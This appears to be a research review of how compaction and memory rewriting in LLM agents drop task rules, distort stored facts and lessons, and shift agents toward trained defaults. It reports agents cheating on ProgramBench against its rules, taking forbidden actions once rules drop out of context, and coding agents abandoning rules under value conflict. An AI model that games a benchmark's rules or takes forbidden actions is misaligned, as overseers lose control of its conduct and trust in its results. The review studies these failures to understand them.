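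They also compared ordinary self-summarization with four alternatives: clearing old tool outputs, saving the full history to a file, removing the model's earlier reasoning before summarizing, and having the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summary. None did reliably better, and some did worse for particular models. With Haiku's summaries, for example, GPT-5.4 fell from 0.59 to 0.43 on PaperBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 stayed within the margin of error. The comparison covered only a handful of tasks, with two runs per task and setting, so it could easily have missed small effects.

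Compaction barely lowers the newer models' scores, but the summaries increasingly omit the task's rules against cheating. The ProgramBench task prompt contains three such rules: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. OpenCode's summary replaces the task prompt along with the rest of the history. Although the compaction prompt contains an explicit instruction to include constraints that should persist, the first summary lacked 0.92 of the three rules on average, the tenth lacked 1.93, and the thirtieth lacked 2.65.

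After one compaction, 69 percent of the rules were still present, falling to 36 percent after ten and 12 percent after thirty. Each compaction after the first kept about 93 to 95 percent of the remaining rules. If each had kept only 69 percent, under 3 percent of the rules would have been left after ten. Rules that survive the first compaction may therefore be more likely to survive later ones.

This reading is less certain because the models that compacted most often count more heavily in the later averages, and those models also dropped the most rules.

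| Model | Compactions per run at 160,000 tokens | Rules missing per summary, of 3 | Summaries missing all 3 | Cheating runs that began before the first compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 0.51 | 0% | 10 of 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 1.76 | 25% | 1 of 11 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 28 | 2.73 | 80% | 0 of 10 |

All three models received the same compaction prompt, so summarizing does not inevitably lose the rules. The differences between models are unlikely to come from the judge, Claude Sonnet 5. One of the researchers labeled 110 summaries without seeing the judge's verdicts and mostly agreed with it. Where they disagreed, the judge had usually been too generous.

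### Rules in real coding sessions

Salle and colleagues also examined SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions between people and agents, because real users add and change instructions as they go, whereas benchmarks give their rules once at the start. They took 44 sessions with at least one compaction and used a model to extract 269 constraints that were still in force at compaction. The next summary kept 81 percent of them, or about 75 percent according to a stricter second judge.

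Summaries dropped 6 percent of feature requirements, which specify what to build. But they dropped 36 percent of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 37 percent of exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone.

The 81 percent in SWE-chat and the 17 percent in CONPACT are based on different kinds of constraints and different judging standards. About a third of the SWE-chat constraints were feature requirements, which CONPACT leaves out because they are not side constraints. If only process instructions and exclusions count, retention in SWE-chat drops to about 64 percent. SWE-chat also accepted summaries that clearly implied a constraint, while CONPACT's judge looked for a stated instruction. This matters because a description of a finished feature often implies the requirement behind it.

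That still leaves a large gap. CONPACT's rules were invented and unrelated to the surrounding work, but this is probably not the main cause. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 real constraints from software issues, in the histories of agents that had worked on those issues, and no method kept more than 29 percent. Most of these constraints came from paragraphs with phrases like "do not" or "never", so they resemble the exclusions that SWE-chat summaries often lost. They all came at the start of histories about 100,000 tokens long, where retention is worst, while people in SWE-chat could give instructions at any point before the compaction. The SWE-chat summaries also came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while the 126 constraints went through small or mid-sized open-weight models and the two methods that write no summary. Position and the quality of the summarizer probably explain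 most of the remaining gap, but no experiment has varied them separately on the same sessions.

### Do summaries keep only what the agent needs to continue?

Salle and colleagues propose that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. An agent can continue without a rule about how to work, although it may do the work wrongly. This fits the SWE-chat categories and the ProgramBench results, where agents kept scoring well after their summaries had lost the rules.

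Agents can also recover lost facts from their files more easily than lost rules, which helps explain why scores hold up even when summaries are poor. But this does not explain why the summary left the rule out, because recovery happens after compaction.

The explanation is incomplete in other ways. Moving a rule from the first message to the last more than doubled its retention in the CONPACT tool-use histories, and calling it important raised retention by about half, but neither change makes the rule more necessary for continuing the work. The explanation also doesn't account for why preference rules survive better, since an agent can continue just as well without knowing whether the user wants metric units. Retention seems to depend on how prominent a rule is when the model writes the summary, as well as on whether the rule is needed for the work.

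In CONPACT, two methods that shorten the context without composing new text, keeping the last five turns and deleting less important words, preserved almost none of the rules. These results count against *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review that cites the 17 percent figure and suggests that rewriting, rather than shortening, causes the loss. The review points to an experiment in which agents solved as many coding tasks with old tool outputs replaced by placeholders as with summarization. But as Salle and colleagues note, both methods in that experiment left the original task prompt in the context, so neither could lose the rules in it.

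It is also unclear whether summaries favor rules that match a model's trained defaults. CONPACT includes two nearly opposite rules, one that forbids the agent from asking for confirmation before making changes and one that always requires it. If the model tends to ask by default, a bias toward defaults should make the second rule survive more often. Wang and colleagues group both under action rules and report results for the category as a whole, so the reported results don't show whether this happens.

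### When a missing rule leads to a violation

Salle and colleagues state in their main text that cheating on ProgramBench began before the first compaction, and that lost rules therefore cannot have started it. Their more detailed analysis supports this only for Claude Opus 4.6, which broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 cheating runs, typically within about the first 30 of 1,400 steps. In 20 of the 21 cheating runs by the two GPT models, the cheating either began after a compaction or had no clear timing, and in 15 of them the latest summary no longer contained the rule that the agent broke.

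This timing is weak evidence that the missing rule caused the violations, because the GPT models' summaries lacked most of the rules most of the time. A better comparison uses the intervals between consecutive compactions in runs that had no violations before the interval began. Agents broke a rule in 0.6 percent of cases when the summary had dropped it and in 0.3 percent when the summary had kept it. With 26 violations in all, the difference could easily be due to chance. In SWE-chat, agents violated 7 of 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again and 26 of 137 preserved ones, which is also inconclusive.

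Experiments that directly tempted agents to break a rule found much larger effects. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a company rule, filled the context with harmless work, and then made a request that the rule forbade. No model broke the rule when it was in context. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30 percent of episodes, ranging from none for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. There were no violations in the 90 episodes where the compacted context still contained the rule, including some where an attacker had tried to influence that context, compared with violations in 38 percent of the 315 episodes where the rule was lost. Agents that had never received a rule took the forbidden action 47 percent of the time, so losing the rule had roughly the same effect as never having had it.

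Chen also had models continue from each other's summaries. With summaries by GLM-5.1, three agents broke the rules in 7 to 13 percent of episodes. GLM-5.1 itself broke them in 53 percent when it received a summary by DeepSeek. The agent evidently matters too, although Chen attributes the failure to the summarizer alone. With the same DeepSeek summarizer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the rules in 33 percent of episodes and DeepSeek in 93 percent. In a separate test, violations rose from 0 to 78 percent over four rounds of compaction. Compliance did not decline for rules in the system message, which the harness preserved.

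The contrast with ProgramBench is probably due to differences in how often agents had the opportunity to break a dropped rule. Chen's agents faced a forbidden request right after compaction, whereas in SWE-chat half of the dropped constraints never became relevant again. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models on tasks such as sorting mail or releasing software, separately varying whether the summary kept the rules and whether the environment offered a way to break them. The study removed the rules on purpose, so its results show the effect of losing them, not how often that happens. Removing the rules led to no violations when the environment offered no way to take a forbidden action. When it did offer one, agents without the rules took it in 55 percent of runs, even though an allowed route to the same goal was open. In another comparison, across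 four kinds of task, violations occurred in 87 percent of runs when summaries omitted the rules and in none when summaries kept them. In these runs the agents were still pursuing the assigned task.

The kind of rule also makes a large difference. In Chen's experiment, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for ordinary company policies, such as a spending limit or a ban on emailing outsiders, but by only 6 points for safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. These figures measure only what the agents did, so the summaries may have dropped both kinds of rule equally often. A model trained to protect private data can do so without a reminder, but its training wouldn't include one company's rule that purchases above $100 need approval.

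## How facts and lessons change when stored memories are rewritten

A rewrite can drop a rule from memory, but it can also add something false, which the agent may then rely on in every later task. The model has many chances to make such errors during consolidation, because it has to decide which episodes belong together and how broadly to state what they have in common.

### Puzzles that GPT-5.4 could no longer solve

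Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested consolidation under favorable conditions. They used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. The solver infers the rule that turns the first colored grid in each pair into the second, then writes a program to apply it. GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of these puzzles without a memory. The researchers gave it correct solutions to the same 19, had it turn them into written lessons, and retested it on the puzzles with the lessons in its context.

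When GPT-5.4 wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it solved 18 of the 19 puzzles, and repeating this update 10 or 50 times did not lower the score further. When it revised its lessons after every puzzle and went through the set ten times, it solved only 10, or 53 percent. Zhang and colleagues give the failure rate as 54 percent in their abstract but 46 percent in their introduction. The count of 10 out of 19 fits the introduction's figure, since 54 percent is roughly the success rate.

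The contrast shrank when the researchers ran the experiment ten times. GPT-5.4 averaged 70 percent with lessons written in one pass over the whole set and 56 percent with lessons revised puzzle by puzzle, so one-pass consolidation does not reliably keep scores near 100 percent. Some of the fall from 100 percent reflects how the researchers chose the puzzles, since a model that solves a puzzle once may fail it the next time. A larger set of 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved in at least half of ten runs without memory gives a fairer baseline. On these, it averaged 59 percent without memory, 55 percent after one pass of consolidation and 39 percent after ten.

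The average fell only slightly after one pass, but results on individual puzzles changed more. With that memory, GPT-5.4 never solved 11 of the 33 puzzles in ten runs. To average 55 percent, it must have solved the other 22 about 83 percent of the time. The lessons apparently made it more reliable on some puzzles and unable to solve others. If each run built its own memory, as the description of the runs suggests, GPT-5.4 failed the same 11 puzzles with ten separately built memories, which random errors would not explain.

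### Newer models and raw episodes

Zhang and colleagues also let four newer models manage their own memories in the OpenCode harness, where they could freely revise and delete notes. The table shows the percentage of 50 puzzles each model solved.

| Model | Without memory | Best score with memory | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
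| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four improved and then declined, but Claude Sonnet 5 still finished above its score without memory. The declines are also somewhat exaggerated, because the best score is the highest of several checkpoints and chance alone would make later scores look worse. GPT-5.5's drop from its peak was only six puzzles.

GPT-5.4 averaged 77 percent when its context contained the original solutions, compared with 43 percent when it contained lessons the model had revised after every puzzle and 39 percent with no memory. To find out where the difference came from, the researchers restricted what the model could do at each update.

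| What GPT-5.4 could do when updating its memory | Percentage solved |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2 |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0 |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Keep the original solutions | 76.6 |

Forbidding the model to rewrite existing lessons recovered only 7 of the 33 lost points, although Zhang and colleagues consider this rewriting the most damaging step. Hiding the old lessons as well recovered another 20. A faulty lesson therefore seems to do much of its damage by influencing the next one, as in a transmission chain. This effect depends on how often the model updates its memory, since hiding the old lessons did not help when the model processed eight puzzles at a time.

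They attribute the last gap, between 70.0 and 76.6, to information lost when the model first wrote a lesson. But GPT-5.4 scored 70.4 when its context contained raw solutions in ordinary language instead of code, so replacing code with prose could explain nearly all of the gap. Context length probably did not cause the wider decline, because filling the prompt with up to 790,000 tokens of other puzzles lowered accuracy by less than four points.

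Whether an agent benefits from choosing when to consolidate is less clear. Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract that agents with this choice mostly kept raw episodes and were twice as accurate as agents forced to consolidate. But in their averages over ten runs, agents with the choice scored only 49 percent against 43 percent for the forced agents when memory was updated one puzzle at a time, and they did worse with batches of eight (40 against 48 percent).

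Repeated abstraction can also work well if the agent can return to the originals. *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Hippocam, which makes old history more abstract with each rewrite but keeps the messages that every note replaced, so the agent can open a note and read them. Using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Hippocam matched or beat six other memory systems on seven of eight measures. On the eighth, a set of simulated science experiments, it did worse than ACE, a system that keeps rewriting a playbook of lessons. Consolidated lessons can evidently remain useful for some kinds of work.

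### How lessons go wrong

Zhang and colleagues identify three mechanisms. One is wrong grouping, in which the model merges lessons from tasks that only look alike. The 19 puzzles came from six families with different rules for selecting objects, such as choosing the largest ones or those of a certain color. After ten passes in one run, GPT-5.4's entire memory was a single lesson: treat the largest object as a frame, erase it along with everything outside it, and hollow out whatever is inside. The researchers then gave the model a puzzle that only required removing every object of one color. The model followed the lesson and failed all ten test grids, but passed all ten without the memory.

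GPT-5.4 could tell the six puzzle families apart. When it was free to keep raw puzzles, it eventually stored examples from every family, though this took 568 puzzles. Under forced consolidation, it had to write lessons before it had seen enough puzzles to sort them into families.

Rewriting can also remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. An agent in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, started with a specific lesson: when a task asks it to examine one object with another, find both objects, then use them together directly. After 80 updates, the lesson recommended the simplest action that advances the current subgoal. After 200, its text began "Prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal", which could apply to almost anything. It was also the top-rated lesson in the memory. The software counted every edit as a vote and did not reset the count when the content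 changed.

Over 15 successive simulated science tasks, an agent that kept merging old and new lessons accumulated overgeneral lessons about five times as fast as an agent that started fresh on each task.

The third mechanism, overfitting, makes lessons too narrow. When all the puzzles came from one family, GPT-5.4's lessons increasingly described the particular puzzles it had seen. Accuracy held steady on exact repeats but collapsed on simple variations.

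A memory can become lopsided even when its sources are balanced. In another ALFWorld run, each update drew on one episode from each of six task types. By the end, 21 of the 38 lessons opened with nearly the same advice to light objects with a desk lamp, though only 8 of the 48 test tasks involved doing this. The largest of the three models that used this memory fell from 41 successes to 22, close to its 19 without memory. Part of this decline may come from the change of writer, since GPT-5.4 wrote the original lessons and the much smaller GPT-5 nano revised them.

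Some lessons had no basis in the tasks. When GPT-5.4 was shown both failed and successful attempts, it wrote a strategy for "glyph-like" objects whose strokes have to shift sideways. None of the puzzle families contained such a rule. The researchers traced the strategy to a line of code that recurred in the failed programs, which the model had apparently treated as a deliberate technique.

### Plans that become facts

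Memories of conversations can change in subtler ways. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) examined 400 memories that language models had written from two collections of long conversations. They compared each memory with the passages the model had cited and with others retrieved from the earlier history. Even with both sets of passages, between 17 and 21 percent of the memories were unsupported.

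In one conversation, a person named Sharon Brown wanted to set up a sports academy and had a supportive social network. Brown was recorded in memory as building the academy with that network's support. Both details have a basis in the conversation, but the plan became an activity and the general support became support for the academy. Another memory recorded that someone had been learning the violin for about four months, when the four months referred to playing the piano.

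Liu and Zhao then followed memories through repeated rewriting. With Gemma 4 31B, the share of memories with altered timing rose from 8 percent when the model first wrote them to 70 percent by the fourth round. The share with altered certainty, meaning whether an event was planned, uncertain or real, rose from 16 to 78 percent. With Qwen3 30B, the shares rose from 7 to 91 percent for timing and from 12 to 93 percent for certainty.

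They call these trends descriptive rather than causal because the number of cited passages, the writer's settings and the set of memories also varied between rounds. A memory that combines many passages has more details to get wrong, so later rounds might show more errors even if rewriting itself caused few of them. The rise is large enough to take seriously, but it does not give a reliable error rate per rewrite.

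When a later question depended on a detail in memory, replacing the correct memory with a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points across three models. Removing the memory lowered accuracy just as much. But a model can admit that it does not know when a memory is missing, and a check confirmed that all three models usually did.

### Facts and decisions under repeated compaction

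Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, also found that a model could recognize when it was missing facts. They had Claude compress 2,000 invented facts about drugs to about 1/37 of their length, then asked about 20 of them. Claude answered 8 correctly and said it lacked the information for the other 12.

The 40 percent success rate is surprisingly high because the summary had about 3,000 characters, enough for only about 54 of the facts in their original wording. When Zahn and Chana repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it answered 25 percent of questions correctly after twofold compression and none after five-, ten- or twentyfold compression. The original result came from a single random sample of 20 questions, so it may not be typical.

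That test involved only one compaction. Zahn and Chana tested repeated compaction with a simulated project conversation that mentioned each of 20 decisions once, such as using Python 3.11 instead of 3.12 or retrying a failed request seven times instead of three. They summarized the conversation, added more work and summarized the result again. On average over five runs, 91 percent of the decisions were still correct after one compaction, 62 percent after two and 46 percent after three.

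Zahn and Chana conclude that the model silently returns to reasonable defaults. However, they deliberately chose decisions that differed from the usual choice and included none that matched it for comparison, so losing any decision would look like a return to a default.

In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) provide a partial check by measuring how well a model could answer questions with no context. They generated ten conversations about software projects and compacted each one three times. Each cycle cut the context to about a sixth of its length and then added about 60,000 tokens of new work. The model correctly answered 90 percent of questions about the original conversation with the full text, 43 percent after one cycle and 37 percent after three.

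The last column below shows how much of the benefit of having the conversation remained after three cycles. It is the gain over no context at that point divided by the gain over no context with the full conversation.

| Kind of information | No context | After three cycles | Full conversation | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's general preferences | 31.8% | 62.0% | 91.1% | 51% |
| Lessons from earlier mistakes | 9.1% | 36.3% | 93.0% | 32% |
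| Facts about the project | 7.7% | 31.5% | 89.3% | 29% |

The model would have answered correctly anyway for nearly a third of the preferences. This explains some of their apparent durability, but even after allowing for it, preferences survived better than project facts. The experiment does not show whether preferences that matched the model's habits survived better than those that did not. Qwen2.5 7B, a small, older model, answered all the questions, so some errors may reflect its difficulty reading long contexts.

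Facts that have no bearing on the current work may disappear. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a coding agent read ten invented facts, such as a rollback deadline, in a file that the experimenters then deleted. After 106 of the 108 compactions, none of the ten facts remained. The two exceptions came after a search by the agent happened to bring the facts back into its context, and the next compaction removed the facts again.

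### Do the changes have a direction?

Loss of detail is the most consistent change. It is largely inherent in summarizing, since a lesson drawn from several tasks has to leave out what distinguishes them. But the lessons did not always become more general in content. The one about frames was very specific about what to do but no longer indicated when to do it, so the model applied it too widely.

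Shortening a text can also make its claims sound more certain, since summaries tend to drop hedges early. Models differ in how much they distort certainty. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) measured this as models repeatedly rewrote their own output, and found that distortions accumulated. The share of texts that kept the certainty of the source kept falling with a Claude 4.5 model but stayed about the same with GPT-5.4 nano. Both did the same task, so the difference must come from the models.

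The direction of change also depended on the subject. In clinical texts, versions that had become too certain tended to stay that way, while versions that had become too cautious often became too certain. Another collection, SPICED, showed no such asymmetry, and overconfident claims in the sweetener texts became more moderate. Both results are evidence against a general tendency toward certainty.

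There is even less evidence that rewriting tends to turn plans into completed events. Liu and Zhao's rates include every change in timing or certainty, whatever its direction. Their examples include plans recorded as accomplished, but also a continuing collaboration with a musician recorded as new. Liu and Zhao do not report how often completed events are recorded as plans.

The idea that preferences grow stronger with each rewrite so far rests only on an illustration. In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who likes mildly spicy food. The memory changes to "likes spicy food" and then to "loves very spicy food", and the agent eventually suggests ghost pepper wings. The first change only drops a qualifier, as real summaries often do, but the second adds intensity, and Lam and colleagues do not measure how often this happens. Their proposed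 measure of drift uses the similarity between embeddings of the memory and the original record, so it would not distinguish a preference that became stronger from one that became weaker.

Rewriting an agent's memory can return its performance to about what it would be with no memory, but it can also make the agent perform worse than that. In WebShop, a simulated online store, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini's success rate was 64 percent with lessons from 8 episodes but only 20 percent with lessons from 128, the same as with no memory. On the puzzles, however, GPT-5.4 did much worse than it did without memory. It could remove objects of one color without help, but it failed because it followed a lesson that its rewrites had produced.

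## Whether an agent that loses its goal returns to its trained defaults

GPT-5.4's faulty lessons show that losing information does not always return a model to its usual behavior. An agent that loses its goal could end up behaving in any of several ways.

### Four predictions

Suppose a user tells an agent to write a monthly report in French on a company's energy use, to act as a skeptical auditor, and not to contact the company's suppliers. After many compactions, little of this remains in the agent's summary.

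An agent that loses its goal might return to its trained defaults. It would then write in English, in the tone of a helpful assistant, and perhaps ask the user what to do next.

An agent that loses its goal might instead continue its recent behavior. If its last few replies were in French, it would go on writing French without being told to. If it had spent the last fifty steps repairing a spreadsheet, it might go on repairing spreadsheets.

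A third possibility is that the agent drifts in no consistent direction, so ten copies with the same instructions end up doing ten different things. Or the agent might keep the task and lose only the rules, so that it still writes the report but emails the suppliers, which it was told not to do.

An experimenter could tell these apart by varying the assignment and the recent work separately.

| Prediction | Different assignments, same recent work | Same assignment, different recent work |
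|---|---|---|
| Return to defaults | Agents become alike and match one that never had an assignment | Agents become alike and match one that never had an assignment |
| Continue recent behavior | Agents become alike and match their recent work | Agents grow apart |
| No consistent direction | Agents scatter | Agents scatter |
| Lose only the rules | Agents do different tasks, with similar lapses | Agents do the same task, with similar lapses |

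The predictions overlap in some cases. The first two agree when an agent's recent behavior is already close to its default. An agent can also keep its task but return to its default on one point, as when a model that emails suppliers unless forbidden to loses the rule against it.

The experimenter also has to measure the default separately, by running the same model in the same situation without the assignment. Even then, a move toward the default is weaker evidence of a return than it seems, because noise alone can cause it. Suppose a personality test scores extraversion from 0 to 1, the assigned character should score 0.9, and the model scores 0.6 without a character. If the model lost the character and its score became uniformly random, the score would be 0.26 from the default on average, compared with 0.30 before. If the model has returned to its default, the distance should be close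 to zero on more than one measure.

A limited literature search found no study that passes an assigned goal through many self-summaries and compares the result with what the agent does when it has no assigned goal. Some experiments measure this default but don't involve summaries. Others let agents rewrite their own descriptions but don't include a run without an assigned goal.

### Locating the default

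Part of a chat model's trained default is a character, the helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character inside the open-weight models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and also answer as itself. In both cases they recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it produces text. Subtracting the average activations for the roles from the average for the plain assistant gives a direction, which they call the assistant axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its default character.

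When the researchers shifted the models' activations along the axis, away from the assistant end, the models took on other identities more readily. When they shifted the activations further, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, theatrical prose. Some self-conversations end in similar prose, so those endpoints may be departures from the default character rather than returns to it. However, the experiment included no Claude or GPT models.

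Lu and colleagues then had each model talk for up to 15 turns with another model that played the user. The models stayed near the default when they helped with coding and writing, but moved away from it when the user described emotional troubles or pressed them on the nature of AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one.

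They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on its previous position. If so, a practical request could bring a model back after a long detour, and small shifts would not simply add up from turn to turn. However, the simulated user was responding to the model, so each message was also partly shaped by the earlier conversation.

A coding agent mostly reads tool outputs and practical requests, the kind of text that kept these models near the default. If an assigned role disappears from its context, the ordinary assistant is a likely replacement. But the axis measures character rather than goals, so a model could be at the same point whether it was maximizing a fund's profits or minimizing its carbon emissions.

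### Roles and rules that weaken while still in the prompt

The most direct evidence of a return to defaults comes from conversations in which the model could still read its assigned role. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, and kept the role description in the system message for more than 100 rounds. Some dialogues were interviews about the character's life and tastes, and others were ordinary requests, such as for a shortbread recipe or a plan for a trip to Lyon. The researchers gave the model the same tests at ten points in each dialogue and repeated the procedure with no role assigned.

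In both kinds of dialogue, the models gradually lost their characters' knowledge and style. On a personality questionnaire, their answers moved away from the character's traits and toward the traits of the same model without a role. This happened even though no dialogue filled more than about three quarters of a model's context window.

Noise could explain part of the personality result, but it does not easily explain the others. During the interviews, models with a role at first answered general questions worse than models without one, then improved until they were about as good. Random errors would not normally make answers better. The models with a role also came to refuse harmful requests about as often as those without one. Accuracy on precise constraints, such as using four different conjunctions, did not fit this pattern, since it never settled at the level of the model without a role.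 Refusals of harmless requests did not fit it either. In the interviews, models with a role started out refusing more of these requests than models without one, and then refused more and more.

Roles weakened faster in the dialogues made up of ordinary requests. The model's tendency to continue its recent behavior could also explain this, because a shortbread recipe contains little specific to HAL 9000, and the context soon fills with answers any assistant might have given. The weakening in the interviews is harder to explain this way, since nearly every question invited the model to speak in character.

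These were mostly small open-weight models, and playing a character differs from pursuing an objective. Still, the models drifted toward their defaults while their instructions were intact, so this kind of drift can happen without a summary omitting anything.

Rules that conflict with a model's trained values may weaken in a similar way. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 requests in a row, with a rule in the system prompt that favored one value over another. One rule required the agent to send raw user records to a data system, and the opposite rule required it to anonymize them first. In some runs, the code contained comments with arguments against whichever rule applied.

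Under this pressure, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 often broke the rule to send raw records but almost never broke the rule to protect privacy. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception and drifted away from privacy. GPT-5 mini also had a rule to save time by skipping a repeated security check, and by the ninth request it was breaking that rule in every run.

The asymmetry suggests that agents drift more easily toward values that training has reinforced. But Saebo and colleagues inferred the agents' defaults rather than measuring them, because they did not run the agents without any rule. The arguments may also have differed in strength. The most forceful comment in favor of privacy was about outside auditors finding violations and the company facing large fines, which might well make a careful human engineer stop and reconsider. Haiku rarely broke any rule without such comments, so its trained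 values may have determined which arguments succeeded without causing much drift on their own.

### A sudden switch after the loss of a prompt

In February 2026, an agent named Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, answered its user's greeting as though Paul were someone else. It also said it could not send messages on Discord, the chat service it was using. Before this, it had received a series of heartbeats, automated messages that wake an agent at set times to check whether anything needs doing. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) reconstructed the incident and ran experiments with the same model.

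The agent failed because of a flaw in the harness, which supplied the persona when a session started but left it out when the session resumed. In one test session, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, while the conversation history remained complete. The first hypothesis had been that the repetitive heartbeats displaced the persona, but the agent never failed in 46 tests with the persona in the system prompt, including an exact replay of the original conversation.

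Fraile Navarro then ran sessions with 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats, followed by the user's greeting. None of the 20 sessions failed when the harness supplied the persona on every turn, but 37 of 40 failed when it supplied the persona only on the first turn. In these failures, the agent replied with the heartbeat acknowledgment code, did not recognize that it was talking to its user on Discord, or did not accept that it was Paul. The table covers the 40 sessions that received the persona only on the first turn.

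| Heartbeats before the greeting | Any failure | Did not act as Paul | Replied with nothing but the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 7 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Putting the persona back in the system prompt reversed the effect. Restoring it just before the greeting prevented failure in all 10 sessions. In another five sessions, the same agent referred to Paul as someone else while the persona was missing, then spoke as Paul again on the next turn, after the harness restored it.

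Some agents without the persona seemed normal but no longer identified as Paul. When the greeting did not name Paul, none of ten agents showed confusion about who they were, but all ten said they were Claude when asked directly. In the original incident, the agent had seemed to recover after the user contradicted it. Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that had recovered in this way who they were, and only one still answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the persona throughout.

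Fraile Navarro interprets the answer "I'm Claude" as a return to a trained default. The agent may instead have taken the only identity its system prompt still supplied, since the remaining 27,478 characters belonged to the harness, whose identity is also Claude. Repeating the test in a harness that uses another name for its assistant would distinguish between these explanations.

In some of the failures, the agent also continued its recent behavior. In 28 of the 40 sessions without the persona, the reply to a human greeting included the heartbeat code, as if another heartbeat had arrived. One agent's name had changed, but it kept following the same routine. When the user tried to correct it, it classified the attempt as a conversation with Paul that was "not for me" and sent the code again.

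The exchange just before the missing prompt strongly affected how the agents behaved. In 20 further sessions, the last exchange before the persona disappeared was a conversation with a person, which included a lot about Paul. None of those agents treated Paul as someone else. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that the latest message largely determines a model's position, although the human conversation differed from a heartbeat in both content and source.

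More heartbeats did not lead to more failures, which is evidence against gradual convergence. In the two-goal example, the chance of keeping the assigned goal keeps falling for several rounds, whereas here most of the change had happened after a single heartbeat. The overall failure rate started at 10 out of 10 and could not rise, but failures to act as Paul started at 8 out of 10 and showed no clear trend either. Unlike a compaction, a heartbeat left the full history in context, so the experiment tests the loss of an anchor and provides little evidence about a memory that is summarized many times.

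### Rewritten profiles and compacted sessions

*MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studied something closer to a chain of rewrites. It placed 25 agents, all running Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert where survival depends on access to water. Each agent had a written profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and the characters ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless. Once an agent had accumulated enough important memories, the harness showed it the original profile, its current profile and some of those memories, and let it rewrite the current profile.

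If training pulls these profiles toward the model's defaults, ruthless characters should add rules that protect others more often than helpful characters add the opposite. In three short runs, the ruthless characters gained a net two protective rules in the first run, two in the second and none in the third, while the deeply helpful characters had no net change in any run. This matches the predicted direction, but only 8 of the 75 agents across the three runs changed their profiles at all.

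A longer set of runs shows how easily such counts can mislead. In one run, the ruthless characters gained nine moral boundaries, but the net gain in rules that protect others was one after the researchers merged close paraphrases and sorted the rest. Many of the new boundaries fitted the original character. Drusa, a ruthless agent, added "I will not use spiritual language to mask the will to power", which sounds principled but doesn't protect others. Another ruthless character, Mire, began with no boundaries, so its list could only grow.

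The experiment had no control group of agents without personas. Training could explain the added rules, but so could the desert story or the display of two profiles side by side, which may imply that a change is expected. The agent also saw its original profile before every revision, which may have kept changes rare. An agent that adds a protective rule to its profile may not behave any differently. Ng and colleagues accept most of these limits and treat their results as descriptive.

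In a larger study, *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how real compactions affect a model's manner, using 57 long sessions between people and coding agents. At various points, they copied the context and asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, so that the question could not affect the session. When asked for its favorite programming language, a model typically said it had no preferences if its context held meaningless filler text, but might answer "Python" and explain why if the context held a long coding session. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual manner of an assistant.

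In this study, long sessions moved models away from their defaults. When the researchers gave one long session to 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower with the session than with filler. Compaction did not return them to their defaults, as the gap changed by an average of only −0.03 points across 169 compactions.

That average rules out a full reset but not a partial one. The main analysis of the 57 sessions used Claude Sonnet 5, whose average gap was 0.165 points, and Ding and colleagues treated any average change within 0.08 points as negligible. A compaction could therefore remove nearly half of the gap without exceeding that margin. The size of the gap also depends on which model scores the answers. When models from five developers did the scoring, their averages differed even in the direction of the gap, though they gave the same result for which of the tested models drifted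 most.

Compaction also seems unlikely to return the models' manner to its trained default. Text from an unrelated session, or from the same session in shuffled order, shifted their manner about as much as the real history did. Text about coding work therefore seems to cause the shift, and a compacted context still contains such text.

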